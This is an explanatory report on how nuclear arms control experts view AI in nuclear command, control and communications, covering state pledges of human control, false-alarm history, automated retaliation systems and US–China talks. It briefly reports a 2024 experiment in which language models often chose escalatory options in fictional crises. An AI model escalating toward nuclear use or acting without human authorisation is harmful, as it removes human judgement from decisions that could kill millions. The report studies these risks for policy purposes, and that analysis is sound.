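# How nuclear arms control experts view AI risks to nuclear command and control

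## Nuclear command systems, AI and the promises states have made

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, facilities, procedures and people that the leaders of a nuclear-armed state rely on to receive warning of an attack, decide on a response and send orders to their forces. Computers have helped run these systems since the Cold War. Since about 2019, specialists in nuclear arms control have studied what changes when artificial intelligence (AI) does more of that work. Most nuclear-armed governments have responded with some version of a human-control commitment, a promise that humans, not AI, will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The specialists disagree about whether that promise is a useful first step or a gesture that requires little of governments.

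Five organisations have done much of the work on this subject. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which Sweden set up in 1966, studies armaments and conflict and publishes yearly estimates of nuclear arsenals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a Washington non-profit that the media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn founded in 2001 to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. The Arms Control Association (ACA), also in Washington, campaigns for arms control agreements and publishes the magazine *Arms Control Today*. The European Leadership Network (ELN), based in London, brings together serving and former European politicians, diplomats and officers. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a much older and broader think tank with a large nuclear policy programme. Most of their publications give a named author's view, not the institution's.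 Some of the five also host Track 2 talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts from rival states. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments, and Track 1.5 talks mix the two.

### From a warning to a launch order

The United States has published more about its system than other nuclear powers have, so a US missile warning is the clearest example. Suppose a satellite picks up the heat of a rising missile. Software checks the signal against known launches and works out a trajectory, and ground radars look for the same object. An older kind of AI already does part of this. Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, that early-warning systems use rule-based programs to identify a launch and then pass the result to human operators for validation.

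The operators have to judge whether the missile is real and where it is going. At the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, a system named Pathfinder merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. The data used to be kept in separate systems, and Mishra and Reiner report that operators now assess threats faster. A machine-learning model could also, for instance, rank the threats or estimate the odds of a false alarm.

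If the officers believe the warning, it goes to the president, along with advice and a set of options. AI could be used at this stage as a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers and interprets information or proposes options but leaves the choice to a person. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, the ACA's executive director, Daryl Kimball (2026), describes leaders with little time receiving a menu of countermoves devised by algorithms.

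In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, puts the time available at minutes if the plan is to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land, and at days or weeks in some other crises. The order then travels as a coded message to crews in submarines, bombers and missile silos, who check that it is genuine and carry it out. AI could help route that message around damaged links. It could also issue the order itself, which is the possibility that alarms people most.

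Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2) from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which writers often confuse. NC2 is the exercise of authority: the president directs nuclear operations through an established chain of command. US doctrine divides it into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces to carry them out. NC3 is the means of performing these functions. The distinction matters for AI because adding a model to the sensor network changes only the means. The president's formal authority stays the same, but the president now exercises it using information that the model helped produce. The boundary of NC3 is also unclear. According to Shanahan, the US Air Force alone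 owns over 100 separate NC3 systems, and far more conventional sensors and networks feed or could feed into them.

Experts also often refer to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. An officer might, for example, accept a false alarm because the software rated it as near certain. Another common term is firebreak, a deliberate technical or procedural barrier that stops an AI output from leading to nuclear use without human action. Keeping a warning system physically disconnected from the launch system is one example.

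Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Strategic stability exists when nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race to build more weapons. It depends heavily on each side's confidence in its second-strike capability. Entanglement means that nuclear and conventional forces share systems or locations, so an attack on one may look like an attack on the other.

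### AI in nuclear forces today

How much AI nuclear forces already use depends partly on what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner include rule-based warning programs, data fusion and software that predicts equipment failures, and by that standard AI has been part of NC3 for decades. These are all narrow tools with bounded tasks. Shanahan, also writing in September 2025, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. The two accounts are probably compatible, because Shanahan seems to have newer learning systems in mind. Shanahan regards the indirect use of those systems, in intelligence and in conventional systems close to the nuclear ones, as all but certain.

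Official US statements about AI in nuclear command have changed quickly. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, did not mention AI directly. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told senators that the command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Cotton also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting these technologies in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests a gap remained in early 2025. Cotton added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

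On 17 March 2026 Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, told a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". In the passage, which Kimball quotes, Correll says they are used to analyse and interpret vast streams of data. His claim goes further than Cotton's, but it is vague. The sentence does not identify the systems, and data analysis could mean anything from maintenance records to missile warning. It does not show that AI has any part in a launch decision. Other nuclear-armed states publish even less, so outsiders mostly have to guess what Russia, China and the rest are doing.

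### What states have promised

In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, recommended that the main powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". A series of statements followed, with similar wording but different coverage. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reproduces most of them. The phrase "human in the loop" causes some confusion. In the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs a person to select and authorise each target, and "on the loop" if a person can only step in to stop it. Applied to nuclear command, "in the loop" means more loosely that a person must take part before a system's output leads to action, and states differ on which actions they mean.

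Britain made an early commitment in its defence AI strategy of June 2022, which guaranteed "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, whatever use the country made of AI in its strategic systems. That August, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint working paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that recognises those three states, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. The three promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the information and advice on which a leader acts. But a working paper creates no legal duty, the three states called this long-standing policy, and, as Shanahan points out, they did not mention AI.

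In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration made the same promise for the United States alone, this time using the phrase "human in the loop". The promise covered all actions critical to informing and executing a presidential decision to begin or end nuclear use. A posture review is national policy, which the next administration can rewrite.

In the first draft of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, the State Department advised governments to keep human control over the same range of nuclear actions. The final version omits that clause, and Shanahan finds no reference to nuclear weapons in it. Because the declaration was voluntary, the omission took away no legal protection, but it removed nuclear use from the main American text on military AI. The wording reappeared in 2024 in the "Blueprint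 for Action", which came out of an international summit on military AI in South Korea. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the document.

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, and both governments' written accounts of the meeting record their agreement on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement brought in China, but it is narrower than the commitment the three Western states had made two years earlier because it covers only the decision and not the actions that inform it. Shanahan calls the wider consensus, which includes this agreement, nonbinding.

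The only commitment written into law is section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Congress passed in December 2024. It makes it US policy that the adoption of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The section does not bind other states, and even within the United States it only declares what "should" happen. The principle also covers only the carrying out of a decision, not the warning and analysis that come before it.

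The UN General Assembly adopted the broadest text, resolution 80/23, on 1 December 2025 without the support of any nuclear-armed state. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), was sponsored by Mexico and demands human control and oversight of all NC3 systems, with or without AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Despite the word "demands", the resolution is a recommendation, and states are to report on these measures voluntarily and without prejudice to their national security.

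The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to a January 2026 commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. The resolution's preamble takes note of France and Britain's own policy of human control and of the Biden–Xi statement, yet France, Britain and the United States all voted against it. A government that votes no may therefore accept the principle of human control but object to what the resolution attaches to it, which in this case included oversight of the entire command system and a call to publish doctrine.

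Russia's position before 2026 was less clear. In a comment to the UN on an earlier resolution about military AI, it described human control over AI-equipped weapons as an important constraint, but opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. In its national report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference, which opened on 27 April, Russia wrote that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role "in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by the country's top political and military leaders, and that technological progress does not change this. *Messages from Moscow*, in the newsletter Strategic Simplicity, called the passage encouraging and apparently the first Russian statement of its kind. The scope of the passage is hard to judge, because "the field of nuclear weapons" could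 cover everything or very little, and a "decisive role" for humans does not rule out some other role for machines.

The United States filed its own report in May 2026, in which the Trump administration committed to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The 2022 policy, including the part about informing decisions, therefore survived a change of president. But national reports are unilateral statements, and the conference ended without an agreed outcome document that might have turned them into a joint one.

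Outside the NPT, India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons "will remain under human control", and Pakistan has said that it supports the principle and wants all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. The Arms Control Association lists no such statement by Israel or North Korea. There is no treaty on the subject between any of the nine nuclear-armed states.

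### The Trump–Xi talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes both governments' written accounts of the September meeting at the White House. The Chinese account states that "AI must be kept under human control". It doesn't mention weapons or nuclear use in that sentence, though Lonergan thinks it echoes the 2024 agreement. The American account announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with an exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. (Superintelligence, or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI.) Neither measure includes enforcement or verification, and Lonergan classes both as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

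The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, gives more of the wording: SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This statement is again about AI in general.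 A week after Bessent spoke, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Taken at face value, Bessent's version is much broader than the Biden–Xi sentence because it covers every kind of major military action, including a nuclear strike. But its public source is one American official's television interview, and the quoted remarks do not single out nuclear weapons. On nuclear use, the 2024 Lima sentence is still the one that both governments have put in writing.

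## What SIPRI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Carnegie say could go wrong

Most of the promises concern a leader's decision whether to use nuclear weapons. Researchers at SIPRI and NTI also do not want a machine to make that decision, but they write more about what happens before it. For example, a warning system could report an attack that isn't happening, or an attack on a satellite in a conventional war could look like the start of a nuclear war.

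### SIPRI's regional studies

SIPRI ran a two-year project on AI and nuclear weapons that ended in June 2020. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, funded it. SIPRI held workshops in Stockholm in May 2018, in Beijing that September and in Colombo in February 2019. Experts gave and discussed presentations, many of which they expanded into essays. In Beijing they also split into small groups to build crisis scenarios and look for ways to reduce the danger.

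The essays are in three volumes, all titled *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. Vincent Boulanin (2019) edited the Euro-Atlantic volume, which has 14 contributors. Lora Saalman (2019) edited the East Asian volume, which has 13, and Petr Topychkanov (2020) edited the South Asian volume, which has eight. All three editors worked at SIPRI, but the views in the essays are the contributors' own.

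The Euro-Atlantic contributors worried mostly that armed forces would adopt AI before they understood its limits. A machine-learning system can fail badly when conditions differ slightly from its training data, and its operators often cannot explain its output. Boulanin reports that several contributors expected AI to worsen existing nuclear risks more than create new ones. If so, many remedies already exist, such as keeping fewer weapons ready for immediate launch.

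East Asian experts saw more to gain from AI. Saalman describes a prevailing view that AI is an equaliser, which a weaker state could use to make up for poor early warning or a small arsenal. Some experts liked the idea of machines that decide by objective criteria and avoid human error, which is almost the reverse of the Euro-Atlantic worry. But there was also fear that a stronger state, which for China means the United States, would use AI to find and destroy a weaker state's forces in a first strike.

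In South Asia, contributors thought that India and Pakistan were still catching up, and they did not endorse the view that AI could cause a nuclear war between the two countries in the foreseeable future. Most wanted steps to reduce the risk anyway. Some favoured a binding treaty to limit military AI, while others thought regional transparency measures were more realistic. Topychkanov quotes an Indian minister who warned the Conference on Disarmament as early as 1988 that command systems were in danger of "becoming increasingly automated".

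In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, which presents the project's conclusions, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) found that all the nuclear-armed states they studied had made AI a priority but had published little about its place in their nuclear forces. They expected adoption there to be slow. They also doubted that AI alone could set off a nuclear war, because political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much. But a state might build more weapons or put existing ones on higher alert even before a rival's AI worked, if its leaders believed that the rival's investment would one day threaten their second-strike capability.

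Boulanin and colleagues recommended teaching officials and experts about the risks, publishing more about military AI, working jointly on problems such as AI safety, and agreeing on limits, possibly including a ban on fully automated nuclear command. They conceded that such a ban would be hard to verify, since inspectors would have to read the code.

These conclusions predate ChatGPT, and the forecast of slow adoption now looks less reliable. In March 2026, Correll said AI is "integral" to US Strategic Command's mission, which suggests faster adoption, at least in the work around nuclear command.

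### Past false alarms and the Soviet "Dead Hand"

Automated warning systems have already raised false alarms. On 9 November 1979, computers at three US command posts showed a massive Soviet strike. The missile force received a preliminary warning and air defence interceptors went on alert. Officers then checked the raw satellite and radar data, found no sign of an attack and cancelled the alert. A software simulation of a Soviet attack had somehow got into the live warning display. On 3 June 1980, a single faulty computer chip caused another false warning of a Soviet launch, during which the number of missiles on the screens kept changing.

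In both cases, as Boulanin and colleagues recount them, the officers could compare the display with other evidence. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had less evidence when the Soviet system Oko reported five missiles coming from the United States on 26 September 1983. His team checked other intelligence but could not establish whether the alarm was false. Petrov reported it as false anyway because he knew the system's weaknesses and reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. A satellite error had caused the alarm.

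Petrov's case has become the standard argument for human judgement in nuclear warning. It is a good argument against leaving that judgement to a program that only classifies sensor data, but a weaker one against current language models, which could probably produce Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles. It is harder to say whether they would do so reliably in an unprecedented emergency.

The Soviet Union also built the best-known automated launch system, Perimetr, which Western writers call the Dead Hand. Boulanin and colleagues date its deployment to 1985. Once someone had switched it on, it checked whether a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil and whether the link to the General Staff's war room still worked. If a weapon had hit and the link was down, the system passed launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker. One reported purpose was to restrain leaders, who had less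 reason to launch early on a doubtful warning if retaliation was certain. The United States built no equivalent because it feared that a malfunction would cause a catastrophe.

On this description, Perimetr would arguably satisfy a promise that humans decide on nuclear use, because officers in the bunker still had to act. But the machine determined when they received the power to act, and on what evidence. Hruby and Miller (2021), in the NTI paper *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a risk researcher's example that the system might mistake a meteorite strike for a nuclear explosion.

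Boulanin and colleagues found that experts generally agree machine learning should stay out of nuclear command and control. Two American military educators, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, are a notable exception. In 2019 they proposed an AI system with responses chosen in advance, because new weapons might leave a president too little time to respond. Hruby and Miller reply that it is hard to see why a nuclear war would be better fought at machine speed.

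### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate warning system can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. To use invented numbers, suppose one in every million events that a system screens is an attack, and the system catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of other events. Out of a billion events, it would catch 990 of the 1,000 attacks and raise about a million false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

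Detecting every attack would barely change the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise that share to about one in a hundred. Adding a second detector with the same error rates as the first would help much more, if the two made their mistakes independently. Both would wrongly flag the same event one time in a million, and about half of their joint alarms would be real. The true frequency of attacks is unknown, and an alarm would be more credible in a severe crisis than in a quiet week. Petrov was in effect estimating how likely his alarm was to be real.

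Participants in SIPRI's workshops in Stockholm and New York disagreed about how a modern Petrov incident would end. Some expected automation bias, with operators seeing less need to check a machine-learning system because it would detect missiles better than its predecessors. A Russian expert answered that such incidents "actually happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert have learned not to rely on one source. Boulanin and colleagues infer that these states would probably combine several AI systems with different algorithms and training data.

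That is the second detector in the example, but real detectors may not be independent. Nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the models partly on simulated data. Two models trained on the same flawed simulation could make the same mistake at the same time.

Other participants objected that a poor or frightened state might skip these precautions, and several named North Korea. Another objection was that people supervising a complex automatic system can lose track of what it is doing and fail to recover in an emergency. This is why US Patriot missile batteries were involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. Operators can also trust a machine too little. Boulanin and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example. Requiring a human to approve each step therefore doesn't guarantee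 that the human will catch an error.

### What AI could improve

Jill Hruby, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, and M. Nina Miller, then a doctoral student, wrote the fullest comparison of benefits and risks. They charted five uses of AI by benefit, risk and effect on strategic stability, relying on their own judgement rather than measurements.

| Use of AI | Possible benefit | What could go wrong | Hruby and Miller's grading |
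|---|---|---|---|
| Communications | Spots cyberattacks and reroutes messages around damage | Attackers target the AI itself | Most beneficial and least risky; probably stabilising |
| Decision support | Combines information quickly and compares responses | Errors spread from conventional systems; users trust the output too much | Real benefits; risks need close attention |
| Early warning | Analyses sensor data faster and more fully | Scarce training data lead to errors; rivals fear for their missiles | Real benefits; mixed effect on stability |
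| Automated retaliation | Ensures a response if leaders are dead | A machine error starts a nuclear war | Riskiest and most destabilising |
| Fully autonomous nuclear delivery systems | Evade missile defences | Hacking, false signals, unpredictable behaviour | Highly risky; states should consider a ban |

Early warning is the most complicated of the five. A leader facing an attack by intercontinental missiles has about 15 minutes to decide how to respond. Software that combined satellite and radar data faster could give the leader more time, and might distinguish a nuclear missile from a decoy or a conventional weapon. Hruby and Miller think such software, used with today's sensors, would probably be stabilising if states managed the risks.

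Their view changes when AI is combined with networks of many new sensors. The United States wants such networks to track hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight and which ground radars detect late. Russia says it built its hypersonic missiles to get past American defences, so it would see better tracking as a threat. A similar network could watch for mobile missiles preparing to launch. China and North Korea rely on mobile missiles to survive a first strike, and might respond by building more of them or by planning to launch on warning, which would make them quicker to fire.

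Faster analysis also creates pressure to reduce human control. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, argued to Congress for moving people in nuclear missile detection from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would only supervise, to benefit from the machines' speed. His proposal concerned detection, not launch, so it would be compatible with a promise of human control that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

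Hruby and Miller wanted states to declare that nuclear use will always require human authorisation. They also suggested a commitment that any decision-support system in nuclear command will always offer leaders non-nuclear responses alongside nuclear ones.

### Escalation from outside the nuclear system

Some of the routes to nuclear war in this literature involve no AI in nuclear command. They depend on entanglement, which James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment analysed in "Escalation through Entanglement", a 2018 article in *International Security*. US early-warning satellites detect both nuclear attacks and conventional missiles, and can cue missile defences. In a conventional war, Russia or China would therefore have an ordinary military reason to attack them. Washington might misread such an attack as an attempt to blind it before a nuclear strike, which Acton calls misinterpreted warning.

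Acton describes two other pressures. A state that expects to lose its nuclear forces, or its control over them, may want to use them first. A state that plans to limit damage to itself by destroying the enemy's nuclear forces may feel it has to act before it loses the sensors it needs to do so. Cyber operations add another problem, because the victim may not be able to tell spying from preparation for an attack. In a 2020 Carnegie report, *Is It a Nuke?*, Acton examined the related problem that an observer may not know before launch whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Image-recognition software could identify the launcher correctly without showing which type of warhead the missile carries.

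Acton's 2018 argument does not depend on AI, but Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer connect it to AI in the 2025 SIPRI paper *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*. AI may convince a state that a cyberattack on a satellite would succeed, making the state more willing to try one. If the satellite also serves nuclear forces, the victim may respond as if its deterrent were under attack.

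Chernavskikh and Palayer then look at two uses of AI in conventional forces. One is in weapons and sensors that could find and destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. An opponent that feared such an attack could be pushed to fire early. They expect the large, varied arsenals of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term, but smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more exposed. They also think worry about American conventional capabilities is probably one cause of China's nuclear build-up.

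The other use is decision support. A system may be good at predicting where a missile will land but bad at inferring what an enemy leader intends, yet present both answers with the same confidence. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment in which language models often chose escalatory options in fictional crises. That result deserves some caution because the models are now several generations old and a simulated crisis has no real consequences.

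*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), an NTI report, covers risks beyond the command system itself. Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 experts about AI in combination with other commercial technologies and grouped the answers into three risks: new vulnerabilities of nuclear forces, new paths to nuclear use, and easier proliferation or nuclear terrorism. The report collects informed opinion without testing it and does not represent a consensus.

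Its most distinctive concern is that attackers could use AI to target the people who run nuclear forces. Phones, apps and data brokers now reveal a great deal about these crews and officials. An attacker could use AI to identify thousands of them, then deceive, harass or distract each one with tailored messages. One interviewee imagined a campaign, prepared over years, that would weaken a country's ability to retaliate by 10% or more. Attackers could also target the president with fake recordings or corrupted data, which several interviewees feared could lead to "good decisions based on bad information". The president could then order a nuclear strike by mistake, even with a human fully in control of the decision.

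### Disagreements about the balance

Shaw and colleagues list three opportunities: better warning, more resilient deterrence with less pressure to race for arms, and better tools for arms control. Their interviewees often said that more sensors and better analysis could reduce false alarms. To guard against a single model's errors, the team suggests requiring several distinct models to vote. SIPRI's workshop participants had used a false alarm from an AI warning system as their main example of danger. The two positions are closer than they look, because both depend on whether the checks are independent and neither group had performance data from a real system.

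The experts disagree more sharply about decision support. Hruby and Miller consider it one of the likelier and more manageable uses. Their example is a system that shows leaders that no massive attack is under way while panic spreads on social media. Chernavskikh and Palayer treat the same kind of tool as a main source of escalation risk, because it can weaken human judgement even when a human remains involved. They probably differ partly because the NTI paper came out before language models could write a fluent briefing in seconds. One person interviewed in 2025 feared that a president would mistake such a briefing for the considered work of experienced staff.

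AI also may not give commanders more time to decide. Boulanin and colleagues point out that AI speeds up warfare as well as analysis, so faster weapons may take away the minutes a commander gains from better warning. Lin (2025), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, sees opportunities for AI in planning and predictive maintenance, where errors are usually easier to correct, and recommends judging its risks within a country's whole nuclear posture. That seems right, because Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. A false warning could do far more harm there than in a country that stores its warheads separately from its missiles, regardless of what each country has promised about human control.

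## The case for a human-control commitment as a first step

Advocates of a human-control commitment generally accept that a false warning, or a misread attack on a satellite, is more likely to cause nuclear war than a machine that launches missiles on its own. They still want governments to start with the launch decision, because automating it would be the worst use of AI in nuclear forces and is also the use that rival governments have found easiest to renounce.

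### Why advocates start with the launch decision

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball proposes several steps, "starting with a formal commitment" by the major nuclear-armed states to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Kimball would prefer a binding agreement but would accept coordinated action. In a speech the same month, which the Arms Control Association published as *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan called the 2024 Biden–Xi agreement "an important starting point" and hoped that Trump and Xi would begin "the harder work" of turning it into concrete measures. Neither Kimball nor Shanahan thinks a commitment is enough by itself. The Arms Control Association's own fact sheet similarly describes the existing commitments as "meaningful first steps".

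A promise of human control could reduce the danger a little even if no further steps followed, provided rivals believed it. Chatham House's commentary *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) describes the 2024 statement as helpful because it eased concern that major powers might automate launch. That concern matters because a state may put its weapons on higher alert if it fears a rival's AI, whether or not the AI works, as SIPRI's researchers warned in 2020.

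The rest of the case is diplomatic. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. A November 2026 paper from Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the Cold War model of arms control is unlikely to work for three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes in several regions. But worry about AI has created momentum for cooperation, and the paper suggests that nuclear risk reduction could "piggyback" on that momentum.

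The paper also answers two common doubts, that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last and that private companies build the technology. It argues that an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years because armed forces absorb new technology slowly. It sees the companies' role as partly an advantage, because their standards and testing practices are already partly public and negotiators can refer to them more easily than to a secret weapons programme.

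The evidence for slow AI adoption is mixed. Correll's testimony about US Strategic Command in March 2026 suggested fast adoption. Three months later, Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Both could be right if adoption is slow inside nuclear command and fast in the systems around it. In that case, a commitment to human control over launch would hold up over time, but it would cover the part of the system that is changing least.

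Chatham House describes how talks might widen from there. Washington or Beijing could share its analysis of a particular AI system and how it might lead to escalation, and the other side could correct its assumptions. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) similarly suggests that nuclear-armed states identify the attributes of AI systems they find destabilising. Neither exercise requires a government to count or give up warheads, which is probably much of the appeal.

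### What China wants from an agreement

Tong Zhao, a Carnegie scholar of Chinese nuclear policy, argued in *View From Beijing* (2020) that arms control with China would probably require confidence-building measures by the United States. His *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) reports that Chinese officials were saying increasingly clearly that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. A short statement about AI fits that order better than talks about arsenals do, because Beijing can present it as a sign of improving relations.

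Even the short statement took a year. Before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, press reports suggested that they would announce a ban on AI in nuclear command. Zhao told Breaking Defense that the two sides "may not be there yet" (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023), and the meeting produced no formal talks on the subject. *Too Much Too Soon*, an analysis on the national security site Lawfare, judged the American aim too ambitious, partly because the two governments had hardly discussed military AI. The United States had also already committed to human control unilaterally, so it had little to offer in exchange.

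In May 2024, State Department official Paul Dean publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western promise of human control, which he called "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour", according to Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms*. That summer the White House said China had refused, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. Fortune (2024) reported that China did not sign the "Blueprint for Action" at the Seoul summit in September. Xi accepted a narrower statement in Lima two months later.

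China may have objected to the Seoul text's wider scope, which includes the actions that inform a nuclear decision. It may equally have preferred a statement between two leaders to a document from a summit hosted by a US ally.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai gives the fullest Chinese account of what an agreement should contain. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2025) wants the leaders to reaffirm human control to stop "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions and so secure the national leadership's absolute control. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 gives a similar reason for human control of weapons, "to prevent unauthorized actions". If officials share Jiang's view, they worry about rogue officers as much as faulty software, and a human-control commitment suits a government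 that already insists on central control of its forces.

Jiang's other requests go much further:

- The two countries would resume talks on strategic stability and compare what each means by "human control".
- They would explore a commitment not to attack the AI systems in each other's NC3, including by corrupting their data.
- They would work towards banning nuclear weapons on unmanned platforms, starting with the Taiwan Strait, the South China Sea and other disputed areas.

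Jiang adds that some Chinese experts see a policy of no first use of nuclear weapons as a way to relieve time pressure and simplify NC3. China already declares such a policy and the United States does not, so the United States would have to make that change. American officials would probably find it easy to reaffirm the human-control commitment but hard to accept many of the other proposals.

In September 2026 Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published paired proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Jiang asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the United States and China could not use the same term to justify different degrees of autonomy. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals.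 It also notes China's position that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. Beijing could therefore tie progress on nuclear AI to its complaints about access to technology.

### Whether the promise is free

Sceptics object that governments give up nothing, because none of them wants a machine to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* expects that any use of nuclear weapons will result from human decisions. A commentary in the security magazine War on the Rocks describes a consensus among nuclear powers that the risk of an accidental war cancels out any benefit of automated retaliation. Even Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser when the two leaders met in Lima, concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the statement may sound like an easy win.

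China refused to make the promise for a year, which suggests that it saw some drawback in doing so, but the drawback may have had nothing to do with automation. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* mentions months of Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. Beijing may have wanted to stay silent on nuclear matters, or to wait for a better offer.

History is better evidence that leaders sometimes want to give up some control over nuclear launches. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, and US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to commanders in some circumstances, as *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not mention AI, and "automatic" may only mean that officers have standing orders. Still, a state that fears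 losing its leaders in a first strike has an obvious reason to want a machine that could retaliate without them.

### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

All these systems serve retaliation. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines whether automation could also help an aggressor. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Political scientists compare a crisis between nuclear powers to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then knows they must swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer might work in the same way, because the consequences do not affect a computer's decision unless someone has programmed it to account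 for them.

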